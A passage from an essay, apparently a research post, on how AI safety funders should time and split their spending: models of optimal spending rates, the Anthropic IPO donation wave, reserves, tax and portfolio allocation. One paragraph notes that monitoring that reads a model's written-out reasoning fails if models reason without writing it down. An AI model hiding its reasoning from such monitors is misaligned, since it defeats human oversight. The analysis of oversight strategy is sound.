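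The factor c represents competition. A dollar buys less influence as AI companies and other groups try to influence the same people. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much. But a group that already has influence can gain more of it more easily, so the first part of the formula for influence, I, includes I itself.

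In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so the first and last preparations add little and the middle ones add a lot. The model multiplies the chance that AI arrives in each possible year by the chance of success in that year, then adds up the results, with a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that would make the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

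The best yearly rates for 2022 to 2030 are below. The figures for two of the hard cases vary slightly within the paper.

| Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that the AI safety field should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, it was spending at most 3%. In the medium case with a median timeline of 2030, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year. In the hard case with a median timeline of 2050, it did less than 2% better.

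The hard row has the widest range because of the S-shaped curve. Saving is pointless if AI is close and the world is badly prepared, but if AI is decades away, the funder can save until she has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer found only a few cases in which a funder who expects AI soon should still save in case it comes late.

The best schedules divided the money about equally between research and influence, whereas the field actually has about eight technical researchers for every advocate. But the equal split depends on how well research and influence can substitute for each other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research because it is cheaper and lasts longer. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder should buy influence quickly, because the field had much less of it than research.

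A month later, Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges and looked for a rule that did well across all of them. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than 30%, because a rule that has to work for many possible dates can't concentrate spending on the early ones.

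### Objections and a simpler model

Cook's model has about 40 inputs, and he wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The model leaves out safety research by outsiders. It also assumes that spending can't affect how soon AI arrives, although delaying AI is the main goal of slowdown advocates.

One reader who builds similar models objected to the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how other donors will respond, since they may save more if she spends quickly, or spend if she saves. His own models treat the problem as a game between donors and lead to different conclusions. Cook replied that AI safety donors share a goal, so treating them as one funder works well enough.

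The objection matters for a donor with $10 million. If the whole field should spend 30% of its capital this year but will spend only 10%, she should spend nearly all of her money now, rather than 30% of it, because her share of the total is too small to close the gap. If the field were spending too fast, she should save nearly all of it.

The same reader found an error in how the model handles an alarm shortly before AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer represented less productive spending by raising the amount spent to a lower power. A lower power gives a smaller result for 500 (million dollars) but a larger one for 0.5 (billion dollars), so the model's output depends on the unit of money. Cook answered that the error doesn't affect the main results, which use millions and assume no spending after an alarm. The reader thought the model had enough other mistakes to make its numbers unreliable, though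 he considered the general approach sound.

In an earlier, simpler model by Dickens, the funder can spend only on research and decides once a decade how much to spend. The funder doesn't know the arrival date or how much research is needed, and estimates of both could be off by a factor of ten or more. If the median arrival date is around 2050, the best plan is to spend at most about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year afterwards.

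In both models, funders should spend faster when AI is closer, but Dickens's highest spending rate is about equal to Cook and Corlouer's lowest. Much of the gap comes from how they value leftover money. Dickens assumed that money would still do good after a safe transition, which gives his funder a reason to keep some, while Cook and Corlouer gave it no value. When an earlier draft of Dickens's model left out that value, his funder also spent much faster, and in some cases spent everything. A funder who cares only about preventing takeover should therefore trust the higher rates more.

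### What has changed since 2022

Neither model fits late 2026 well. The funder in Dickens's model decides only once a decade, so she can't choose between 2027 and 2029. Cook and Corlouer's formula for arrival dates gives the next few years very little probability, and they noted that giving those years more would raise early spending.

| Input | Cook and Corlouer, 2022 | Late 2026 | Effect on spending now |
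|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2030, 2040 or 2050 | About 2031 for automated AI research (Greenblatt), 2038 for transformative AI (Ord) | Faster |
| Capital for AI safety | $4 billion | Unknown, but probably much larger | Faster |
| Growth of that capital | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | Depends heavily on the prices of AI shares | Unclear |
| Competition for influence | A dollar buys 60% as much as in 2015 | Stronger, with one industry committee raising $125 million in 2025 | Faster, before prices rise further |
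| Research by AI systems | Left out | Already cheap for some problems | Slower for research that AI will soon do |
| Field's yearly spending | At most 3% of capital | About $1.85 billion, with some double counting | Slower, because the field is less far behind |

The $1.85 billion in spending expected for 2026 is almost half the total capital in the 2022 model. If the field now has $6 billion, it is already spending 30% of its capital a year. If it has $37 billion, it is spending 5%, which is too slow for anyone whose median AI timeline is near 2030.

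Donors' money can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer based their 2022 estimate on about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company collapsed within three weeks of publication. A donor who had saved their money because they expected Bankman-Fried to keep funding AI safety would have made a serious mistake.

### The money from Anthropic

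Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In February the company had already let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. The listing should eventually let them sell far more.

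Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* how much of this wealth might go to charity and when. At the closing price on 23 November, the commitments in the first two rows below were worth about $144 billion.

| Source | Estimated value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | About $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
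| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion at the offer price | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Most employees can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders must hold some shares for up to a year. Many employees will give through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the recipients later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay in them for years.

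Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that global poverty and animal welfare charities are preparing for the same donors. It quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have ever "actually managed to empty the safe". If AI safety received 5% of the $144 billion over ten years, it would gain $720 million a year, an increase of about 40% on 2026. If it received 20% over five years, it would gain $5.8 billion a year and have four times as much as now.

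Under the inverse rule, a dollar's value is inversely proportional to existing funding, so a dollar would then do 24% to 72% of the good it does today. A funder who waited until 2029 would need a project 2.1 to 6.4 times as good as today's best, up from 1.55 times. *Giving now vs later for existential risk*, an earlier essay by Dickens, also accounted for other people's future spending. It considered spending a century away, whereas some of Anthropic's staff may start giving in six months.

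Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor to effective altruist causes, made this argument in December 2025 in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. In his example, $100,000 would add 9% to the funding available that year but only 1% to the next year's. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began to support it. He also warned that Anthropic could fail or take a long time to go public, or that its staff might prefer other causes. Anthropic has since gone public, but its staff may still prefer other causes.

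### Where early dollars are worth most

Early money does the most good where it prepares the field to use later money well. Experienced managers and grantmakers are already scarce. A new group that gets $500,000 in early 2027 could have experienced managers and a record of results by 2028, when a much larger donor is looking for somewhere to give. Without such groups, donors will hold on to their money or give it to groups that are already famous.

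Anthropic's staff are most likely to fund technical research, since they know it best. A research grant made now is therefore worth much more than the same grant in 2029, provided it produces results sooner. If the funder can't find a good research project in the next year or two, she should probably use the money for something else instead of saving it for research.

Advocacy is different because the new donors may avoid funding it. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, but groups that want to stop or tightly restrict AI development can hardly count on money from its shareholders. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 essay, raises a related worry that a company's staff could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Even an honest watchdog would find it harder to criticise Anthropic if most of its budget came from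 Anthropic shares. Independent money for oversight will probably still be scarce in 2029, so a funder can save some money for it without expecting other donors to meet the need first.

Saving money for advocacy is still risky. If AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, money from the spring sales will come too late to pay for much hiring, training or lobbying, so only money that donors can spend now would help.

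### A reserve for a late emergency

A funder might keep some money for the period just before AI arrives, when everyone can see what is happening and officials want advice. Cook and Corlouer tested this by adding an alarm that tells the funder exactly when AI will arrive. The total value of her spending rose by 36% if she could spend 10% of her money in the final six months, and by 56% if she could spend 20% in the final year. The exact percentages are not very reliable because of the error with units.

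They assumed that the donor could spend only a small part of her money because she might doubt the alarm, struggle to sell investments, or have too little time to make grants. They also expected money to buy very little research at that stage, when only a few people inside AI companies would have access to the most advanced models. Money spent on influence would achieve somewhat more, especially through organisations that officials already trusted. A reserve is therefore better suited to funding advocacy than research, mostly through groups that exist before the alarm.

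The disagreement over METR's study of Anthropic suggests that a real alarm would be harder to recognise, so a funder who waits for certainty will probably keep her reserve too long.

The reserve can also pay for work after a warning event. The earlier estimate, that the chance of a policy window must be at least 33%, was based on leftover money being worthless. But if no window opens before 2029, the funder can still spend the money then. The required chance falls to about 18% if that spending does lasting good, or about 27% if it pays only for work with short-lived effects.

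Those thresholds apply only to the amount groups can use well at short notice. An advocacy group with ten staff can't hire 50 good lobbyists in a month. For the funder with $10 million, a reserve of $1 million to $2 million seems reasonable, though this figure is a judgement and doesn't come from a model. She should agree beforehand which groups would get the money and what they would do with it, so she can pay them within days. She should also set a date by which she will spend the reserve even if nothing has happened.

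### AI shares as a hedge

If the funder saves money, she could hedge against fast AI progress by buying shares in AI companies. Their prices should rise if AI progresses faster than investors expect, so she would have the most money when she needs it most. In exchange, she would have less money if AI progresses slowly.

Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving soon. An ordinary share fund grows 15% either way. AI shares triple if AI arrives soon and otherwise fall to 36% of their price, so both investments have the same average return. The table shows how much good each dollar invested would do, where a dollar spent if AI is slow to arrive does 1 unit of good.

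| How much good a dollar does if AI arrives soon | Ordinary share fund | AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as much as if AI is slow | 1.84 | 2.95 |
| The same | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Half as much | 0.98 | 0.70 |

Holding shares as a hedge works very well if money is three times as useful when AI arrives soon than when it arrives later. It does harm if money is less useful when AI arrives soon. This could easily happen, because the share price may rise only a few months before the important decisions, when nobody can hire people fast enough to spend the gains.

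Other donors' holdings weaken the hedge further. Anthropic's staff and founders will be richest if AI advances quickly. KSL reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. AI safety may therefore have more money than it can use if AI advances quickly, and too little if progress is slow. A small funder can do more good by holding ordinary investments that keep their value if AI shares crash.

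A single company's share price is also a poor measure of AI progress. Anthropic's shares fell 21%, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of $87.64 two trading days later, for reasons that had little to do with how soon AI will automate research. On the last of those days, Anthropic's shares fell while the Nasdaq rose about 6% because Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* describes AI shares swinging sharply as investors wonder whether heavy spending on AI will pay off.

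Owning the shares also creates a conflict of interest. Strict rules or a treaty to slow AI would probably lower their price, so a funder who pays for advocacy would lose money if it succeeded. The loss matters less if she holds the shares as a hedge, because a slowdown would also give her more time. But owning them could bias her judgement, and opponents could fairly ask why she profits from the companies she calls dangerous. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, although the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

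### Charities, lobbying groups and tax

In the United States, the choice also affects a donor's tax bill. Gifts to a 501(c)(3), an ordinary charity, are tax-deductible, but the charity can't support candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Gifts to a 501(c)(4), a social welfare organisation, aren't deductible, but the organisation can lobby without limit and take part in elections as long as that isn't its main activity.

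Charities can lobby more than many donors think. A charity can choose a test that lets it spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $2 million budget could spend $250,000. Under this test, a meeting with a legislator counts as lobbying only if the charity takes a view on specific legislation. A charity could explain extinction risk to every office in Congress, or ask an agency to use its existing powers, without using any of its allowance. Several groups that campaign for a pause in AI development are charities. A donor needs a 501(c)(4) mainly for sustained work on bills and for elections.

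Suppose a donor's combined federal and state tax rate is 40%. If she gives $100,000 to a charity, she saves $40,000 in tax, so the gift costs her $60,000. At the same cost to her, she could give $60,000 to a lobbying group. The lobbying group therefore has to do 1.67 times as much good per dollar (100 ÷ 60) to be the better choice.

That figure varies a lot between donors. Since 2026, the federal deduction has saved at most 35 cents per dollar, and it doesn't apply to gifts below 0.5% of the donor's income. A donor who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 saves no federal tax, so a lobbying group only has to do as much good per dollar as the charity. The engineer with savings will also save little tax, because she will have little income to deduct from during her free year.

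A lobbying group has to do even more good per dollar to match a charity when the donor gives shares that have risen greatly in price. Suppose she would owe 25% tax if she sold $100,000 of shares that cost her almost nothing. The shares are then worth $75,000 to her. Giving them to a charity saves her $40,000 in tax, so the gift costs her only $35,000. Giving them to a lobbying group costs her the full $75,000, so the group has to do 2.1 times as much good per dollar as the charity. If she works at Anthropic and the company adds three shares for each one she gives to charity, the group has to do more than eight times as much.

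This is another reason to expect most of the new money to go to charities. Donor-advised funds and private foundations also rarely give to lobbying groups, because the law restricts such grants. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent only $310,000 on lobbying, while large technology companies spent more than $100 million. Under the inverse rule, advocacy would easily clear a hurdle of 1.67 in a field with one advocate for every eight researchers. But a charity that does advocacy may be just as short of money, and its donors also get the deduction.

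If the funder puts her reserve in a donor-advised fund, she gets the deduction immediately and the investments grow tax-free, but she can't take the money back. After a warning event, she could use it to pay for research and general briefings, but probably not for a campaign to pass a bill. Before she sets up the reserve, she should decide how much she may want to spend on lobbying and keep that amount in her own name, even though she will owe tax on its growth.

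## Combining the estimates into a portfolio

Some of the estimates for engagement, research and training are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so the funder can't use them to calculate exact percentages for her portfolio. She can still work out which option should get her next grant, and how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the answer.

### The equal-margin rule

Someone who controls a whole budget should move money between the options until the last dollar in each does equal good. If the last dollar spent on engagement does twice as much good as the last dollar spent on research, moving a dollar from research to engagement does more good overall. Each move narrows the gap, because the best engagement projects get money first and the least valuable research loses it first. An option should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent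 elsewhere.

The rule comes from ordinary economics. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spending the Marginal Dollar* uses it to work out how a shopper should divide his income between clams and potatoes. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* applies it to charity. Giving ten times as much to one cause might do only twice as much good, in which case a donor should move on to another.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the larger donors to AI safety, uses software that follows the rule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a round in which twelve advisers estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much he trusted each adviser. The software allocates the most valuable dollars first and works downwards until the money runs out. The round produced recommendations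 of about $19 million. The software doesn't let advisers enter a value per extra dollar that rises as a group gets more money, so they can't express that a group would waste $500,000 but could open a useful office with $2 million.

### A three-option example

The numbers in this example are invented. A community spends $10 million on engagement, $60 million on technical research and $30 million on field-building. The scores below compare how much good each option does in each period when its spending grows by a given percentage. Field-building scores low before 2029 because recruits need time to become useful.

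| Option | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | After 2036 | Weighted score, short timelines | Weighted score, long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Technical research | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| Field-building | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.60 | 3.13 |

The short-timeline column weights the three periods at 60%, 30% and 10%, so engagement scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.3. The long-timeline column uses 15%, 35% and 50%. Both sets are more extreme than the planning weights from the standard and equal leverage multipliers, so they are a good test of how much timelines matter.

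The example uses the inverse rule, under which the value of an option's next dollar is its score divided by its spending. Returns are therefore logarithmic. An option's total value is its score multiplied by the logarithm of its spending, so each doubling of its spending does the same amount of good. The last dollar spent on each option does equal good when spending is proportional to the scores, which gives the ideal shares below.

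| Option | Spending now | Ideal share, short | Ideal share, long | Value of the next $1 million, short | Value of the next $1 million, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | $10M | 34% | 29% | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Technical research | $60M | 43% | 31% | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Field-building | $30M | 24% | 39% | 0.053 | 0.104 |

The ideal shares differ a lot between short and long timelines, but in both cases the next dollar goes to engagement, with field-building second. Engagement stays first unless its score is more than 4.3 times too high on short timelines, or more than 2.3 times too high on long ones.

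Those margins are small beside the hundredfold range in the earlier estimate for advocacy. But the funder should use her average expectation, and a serious doubt may lower that average by less than half. If she thinks engagement is equally likely to match its score or to be a tenth as productive, its average productivity is 55% of the score. The score is then about 1.8 times too high, and engagement still comes first. If she puts the chance of the lower figure at 90%, the score is 5.3 times too high and field-building comes first on either timeline.

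Engagement wins because it receives so little money, even though it doesn't have the highest score on either timeline. If returns didn't diminish, the next dollar would go to research if timelines are short and to field-building if they are long. If returns grew with the square root of spending, engagement would still win, but only by a factor of 1.9 on short timelines and 1.3 on long ones. The funder therefore needs a reason to believe that returns are logarithmic.

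Cotton-Barratt offers an argument for logarithmic returns. Suppose a field has as many problems that cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as problems that cost $10 million to $100 million, and that harder problems are no more valuable to solve. The second group costs ten times as much as the first and does the same good, so each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same benefit. He thinks the argument applies to lobbying for a range of related policies as well as to research. When he simulated people working on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the one before, returns diminished more slowly than a logarithmic curve implies. Doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, while a logarithmic curve would halve it.

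He warns that the approximation can fail when a field is new, and doesn't fit a field where one success is worth far more than all the others. The curve favours AI safety advocacy but is least reliable there, because advocacy may have both problems. Few people work in it, and a treaty between the United States and China could be worth more than every smaller law combined.

Many people in the field also want more money for engagement. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a career guide, cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field. The February 2026 survey had 59 public responses, and only 15% of those who answered chose technical research as a priority for significantly more resources. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of views, and had given them essays in favour of some of the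 answers. The organisers thought this effect was real but smaller than he suggested. Either way, because the respondents had read the same essays, their answers are weaker evidence than 59 independent opinions would be.

### Why a small donor should usually choose one option

The ideal shares describe how the whole community's money should end up. The community already spends far more than the ideal share on research, so a funder who divides her own $10 million in those shares gives too much to research. On short timelines, she would give $3.4 million to engagement, $4.3 million to research and $2.4 million to field-building. In the example, this would do 38% less good than giving all of it to engagement. On long timelines, copying the ideal shares would do 31% less good.

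A donor with much more money should spread it. The table shows where new money should go if nobody can move the existing $100 million.

| New money | Engagement / research / field-building, short | Engagement / research / field-building, long |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | $10M / $0 / $0 | $10M / $0 / $0 |
| $100M | $58M / $25M / $17M | $49M / $3M / $48M |
| $300M | $125M / $111M / $64M | $108M / $65M / $127M |

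Research should get its first new dollar only after the other two options have received about $41 million if timelines are short, or about $91 million if timelines are long.

*The one charity theorem* gives the general argument in a few lines of calculus. Let u be the total good that a set of charities does, and let a donor give x₁ to the first charity, x₂ to the second and so on. If her gifts are small, they change u by about

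u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ,

where each uᵢ is the good that the next dollar does at that charity. Moving a dollar to the charity with the highest uᵢ always increases the sum, so she should give everything to that charity. The argument holds even if the charities depend on each other, because a small gift barely changes the values of the others. It also holds if the donor is unsure of the values, since she can use her best guesses.

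The argument can fail if a gift is large compared with the charity. In the example, $10 million doubles spending on engagement and halves the value of the next dollar, but engagement is still the better option. Individual groups are much smaller. On the earlier assumption about salaries, the Center for AI Policy cost only about $2.3 million in total, so the funder would probably need several advocacy groups to use her money well. She can choose one option and still support four or five organisations. If the engineer gives away $5,000, she should usually choose one group.

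A donor might also split a gift if she knows two groups each need a small sum to reach a goal, such as the last $50,000 of a salary. She rarely knows this, because other donors may fill the gap first. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* adds two practical reasons to spread gifts. A donor may learn more about groups she supports, and she may become discouraged if her only grant fails. A few small grants would keep her informed, and she can avoid some discouragement by writing down beforehand how likely she thinks the main grant is to fail.

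### Why investing is a poor guide

Investors spread their money because a loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps. If a retired person's savings double, she can take better holidays, but if she loses everything, she can't pay the rent. She will therefore accept a lower average return to avoid ruin.

A donor who cares only about expected impact has no reason to split her money just to make her results steadier. Suppose one grant has a 10% chance of cutting takeover risk by 0.1 percentage points, while another is certain to cut it by 0.008 points. The first cuts risk by 0.01 points on average. Splitting the money equally would cut it by 0.009 points on average, so her results would be steadier but she would expect to achieve less. The people whose lives are at risk gain nothing from steadier results. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* points out that philanthropy has no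 equivalent of going bankrupt.

The world as a whole still benefits from trying many approaches. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give more, advises donors to include this benefit when they compare charities and then give everything to the best one. An approach that nobody else is trying can therefore deserve a higher estimate, and the donor doesn't have to fund several approaches herself.

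### Counting leverage only once

The planning weights already account for the greater leverage of early work by giving more weight to the period before 2029. If the funder also raises the scores for that period for the same reason, she counts that leverage twice. Tripling all three scores before 2029, for example, would change the ideal shares on short timelines from 34%, 43% and 24% to 35%, 49% and 16%, wrongly cutting field-building's share by a third.

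The scores for a period should therefore compare the options with each other. Field-building scores low before 2029 because people take time to train, regardless of how much leverage the period offers. A funder can include leverage in the scores instead if she uses weights without multipliers.

Neglectedness is even easier to count twice. Ord's extra multiplier for neglected work, in *Broad Timelines*, overlaps with Greenblatt's account of leverage, so a planner who used both would double-count it. The example also divides each score by existing spending, which already gives engagement credit for being neglected. If the funder also tripled engagement's score because so few people work on it, its ideal share on short timelines would rise from 34% to 61%.

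### When a method needs someone to use it

The example adds up the benefits of each option, as if research were equally valuable whether or not anyone applied it. Suppose instead that risk falls only if a good enough safety method exists and AI companies apply it. If there is a 60% chance that the method exists and a 10% chance that companies would apply it, the chance of both is 6%.

| What a grant changes | Chance that both happen | Gain |
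|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% | – |
| Five more points on application | 0.60 × 0.15 = 9% | 3 points |
| Five more points on the method | 0.65 × 0.10 = 6.5% | 0.5 points |

Raising the chance of application by five percentage points is worth six times as much as raising the method's chance by five points. If the method had a 10% chance and application a 60% chance, improving the method would be worth six times as much instead. The value of an extra point on either one is proportional to the chance of the other, so the less likely one deserves more effort unless it is also much harder to improve. With the original figures, engagement is the better choice as long as adding a point to application takes less than six times the resources of adding a point to the method.

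Which case resembles the real world depends on how powerful the AI is. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has said that companies could remove much of the risk from misaligned AI by doing about 40 things, none of which seems hard. He has also become much less optimistic about how many of them companies will do. His view implies that methods exist but companies don't apply them enough. But he may have meant only AI near human level. For AI far beyond human ability, researchers have no agreed method, so a law that required one would give regulators little to enforce.

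The answer also depends on the method. If a filter is cheap enough, companies may be 90% likely to use it once it exists. If the chance that it will exist is 60%, raising that chance by five points adds 4.5 points to the chance that the filter is both developed and used, while raising the chance of use by five points adds three. For a method that companies would adopt only under a treaty, the chance of use may be below 10%, so nearly all the value of developing it depends on advocates.

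The equal-margin rule still works when the options depend on each other, but funding one option changes the value of funding the others. If advocates raised the chance that a safety method is applied from 10% to 60%, each extra percentage point in the method's chance of working would become six times as valuable. Research that looked like a poor choice before a law passed could then be the best use of the next grant.

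### Approaches that fail together

Two approaches can also be alternatives, where either one would be enough to prevent a disaster. Suppose the first has a 30% chance of success. A second team that copies it closely and succeeds only when the first does would add nothing. A different approach with an independent 20% chance of success would work in a fifth of the 70% of cases where the first fails. It would add 14 percentage points, even though it is weaker by itself.

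A community can make this mistake without noticing, because ten laboratories look like ten independent chances of success. Laboratories that all try to catch dangerous plans by reading the reasoning AI models write out before they answer will all fail if companies build models that reason without writing anything down. Five advocacy groups that rely on the same party's goodwill may lose their access in the same election. The funder should ask what would make a new project fail and how many existing projects would fail for the same reason.

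When an outcome needs both a method and someone to apply it, it is better for the two to fail in the same cases than in different ones. In the earlier case, both succeed 6% of the time if they are unrelated. If companies applied safety methods only when a good one existed, the figure would be 10%, because every attempt to apply a method would have a good one available. Researchers and advocates can make this overlap more likely by agreeing early on which test a law should require, so that the test is ready when the law passes.

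### Disagreement between worldviews

Some disagreements about the portfolio come from different basic assumptions as well as different estimates. One person might think ordinary research will make AI safe enough if companies use it, while another thinks only a global halt can work. Worldview diversification means dividing money among several such sets of assumptions. Karnofsky (2016) set out this approach for the organisation that is now Coefficient Giving because many of the comparisons he wanted to make depended on very debatable questions.

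Coefficient Giving now divides its work among four worldviews, which focus on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. It considers moral disagreement the strongest reason for this split. If one person thinks a chicken's suffering matters and another thinks it doesn't, no experiment will show who is right, and the two may not share a scale for comparing causes. Coefficient Giving therefore funds each worldview according to how credible that worldview seems, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard. It thinks smaller donors and those more confident in one worldview can reasonably focus on a single area.

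This argument is much weaker for dividing money between engagement and research. People who disagree about a halt mostly disagree about facts, such as whether today's methods will work on more powerful AI and whether governments would keep an agreement. The funder can assign probabilities to these questions and compare the two options by how much they cut takeover risk. Moral disagreement matters more if one option aims to improve the future after a safe transition, since people differ about what a good future would contain.

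Dividing money by worldview can also waste some of it. Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that it may miss changes that would be better by every worldview's standards. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist each control $5 million and value three projects as follows.

| Project, per $5 million | Value to the pessimist | Value to the optimist |
|---|---|---|
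| Campaign for a global halt | 10 | 0 |
| Cheaper safety filters | 0 | 10 |
| Campaign for a government testing office | 8 | 8 |

If each funds a favourite project, each gets 10. If both fund the campaign for a testing office, and the second $5 million does as much good as the first, each gets 16. A funder torn between the two views can make the same trade between them. Sempere thinks trading between worldviews could probably fix the flaw, but regards it as a patch on an approach with deeper problems.

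Tallinn's process in 2024 combined several viewpoints without requiring them to agree. Six advisers judged applications in a main track, while separate groups of three focused on fairness and freedom. The main-track advisers recommended about $1.5 million for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the freedom group $42,000 and the fairness group nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the system to favour grants that at least one adviser is excited about, which lets it fund unusual projects but also ones that a single adviser has misjudged. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one adviser called the process slow and bad for applicants, and guessed that its grants do somewhat more than half as much good as a better system would with the same budget.

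### Several funders at once

If several donors read the same analysis, they may all fund the same option. In the three-option example, suppose each donor gives $10 million. On short timelines, engagement is the best choice for the first four donors. On long timelines, it is the best choice for only the first two, and a third would do more good with field-building. If four donors chose engagement without telling each other and timelines turned out to be long, the fourth gift would do only 58% as much good as it would have done in field-building.

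*Diversity In Giving* (2011) reports a friend's suggestion that donors whose choices are correlated might diversify or choose partly at random. Either would help if the donors couldn't communicate. The funder can do better by telling other donors what she plans to fund, asking about their plans, and paying in stages so that she can stop when a group has enough. The largest funders should also say which good proposals they turned down, because small donors can't otherwise see those gaps.

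Sharing plans also makes it easier for other donors to give less because of her grant. Before she promises anything, she should ask what those donors would do without her grant. She should also prefer groups that they have firmly turned down for reasons she finds unconvincing.

### Personal fit

Personal fit is how well someone's abilities and interests suit a kind of work. It matters more to the engineer than to the funder, who can hire people for whichever option she chooses. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. In the example, an extra unit of engagement is worth 4.8 times as much as an extra unit of research if timelines are short, and 5.6 times as much if they are long. If the engineer would be six times as productive in research as in advocacy, she should choose research in both cases. The headcounts implied that she would need to be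 about eight times as productive, but few people can estimate their own abilities precisely enough to distinguish six times from eight.

80,000 Hours recommends advocacy only to people who can understand what an audience cares about, get on easily with strangers, accept small gains and cope with hostility. Someone who hates adapting her message to people she disagrees with will probably dislike the work. Lack of expertise is less of a problem than many candidates think. Experience at an AI company makes an advocate more credible, but the most useful background is a job in a legislator's office or a government department.

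A bad advocate can do more harm than good, because legislators' staff have little time and one poor meeting can make it harder for other groups to get in. A weak researcher mostly wastes her own time and her supervisor's. An engineer who is unsure of her abilities should therefore start where she can do little damage, for example by volunteering on an election campaign or joining meetings led by an experienced lobbyist. The job market is also small, and 80,000 Hours suggests that people without relevant experience first spend a year in politics, communications or another kind of advocacy. If timelines are short, that year takes up much of the time they have left to contribute.

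The funder may likewise be better at judging some grants than others. The two research grants compared earlier differed in value by a factor of 4.5, almost as much as engagement's lead over research when timelines are short. If her technical advisers can find unusually good research projects and she knows nobody in Washington, her best research grant may be worth more than her best advocacy grant. She could also give the money to a grantmaker who knows the advocacy groups well, if that person's judgement is good enough to justify the extra step.

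## Checking results and deciding when to change the split

The funder must decide on her next grants long before she knows what the last ones achieved. A treaty can take a decade, and nobody can observe a takeover that research prevented. She needs earlier signs of progress, and she should choose them before she pays, because afterwards she and her grantees will be tempted to pick whichever signs make the grants look good.

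| Option | Early sign | Stronger sign, usually later | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A legislator states the risk publicly or sponsors a bill | A legislator changes her vote, or an amendment survives into law | Number of meetings |
| Technical research | An independent team gets the same result | Developers use the method on released models and keep using it | Number of papers |
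| Field-building | More trainees than similar rejected applicants work in the field | Employers say the next candidate would have been clearly worse | Share of graduates with jobs |

### Watching legislators

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 members of Congress have raised AGI or loss of control in public, with a doubling time of about 5.5 months. Both figures come from a tracker kept by AIPN, apparently the AI Policy Network, which counts members regardless of what they want to do about the issue.

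The 5.5-month doubling time probably describes only the recent rise in the number of members who have spoken. It can't describe the whole period since early 2023, when only a handful had spoken, because a count that started at four and doubled that fast would reach all 535 members by mid-2026. Growth from four to 40 means doubling about once a year. At that slower rate, the count would take almost four years to reach all of Congress instead of two.

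The AI Policy Network also lobbies the people it counts. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes several members at a single House hearing in June 2025. One of them, Jill Tokuda, was responding to testimony about superintelligence from Mark Beall, whom the Office of Rep. Min identifies as the network's head of government affairs. The members may have been sincere, but the network has a reason to count generously, and one good witness at a single hearing can add several names to its count.

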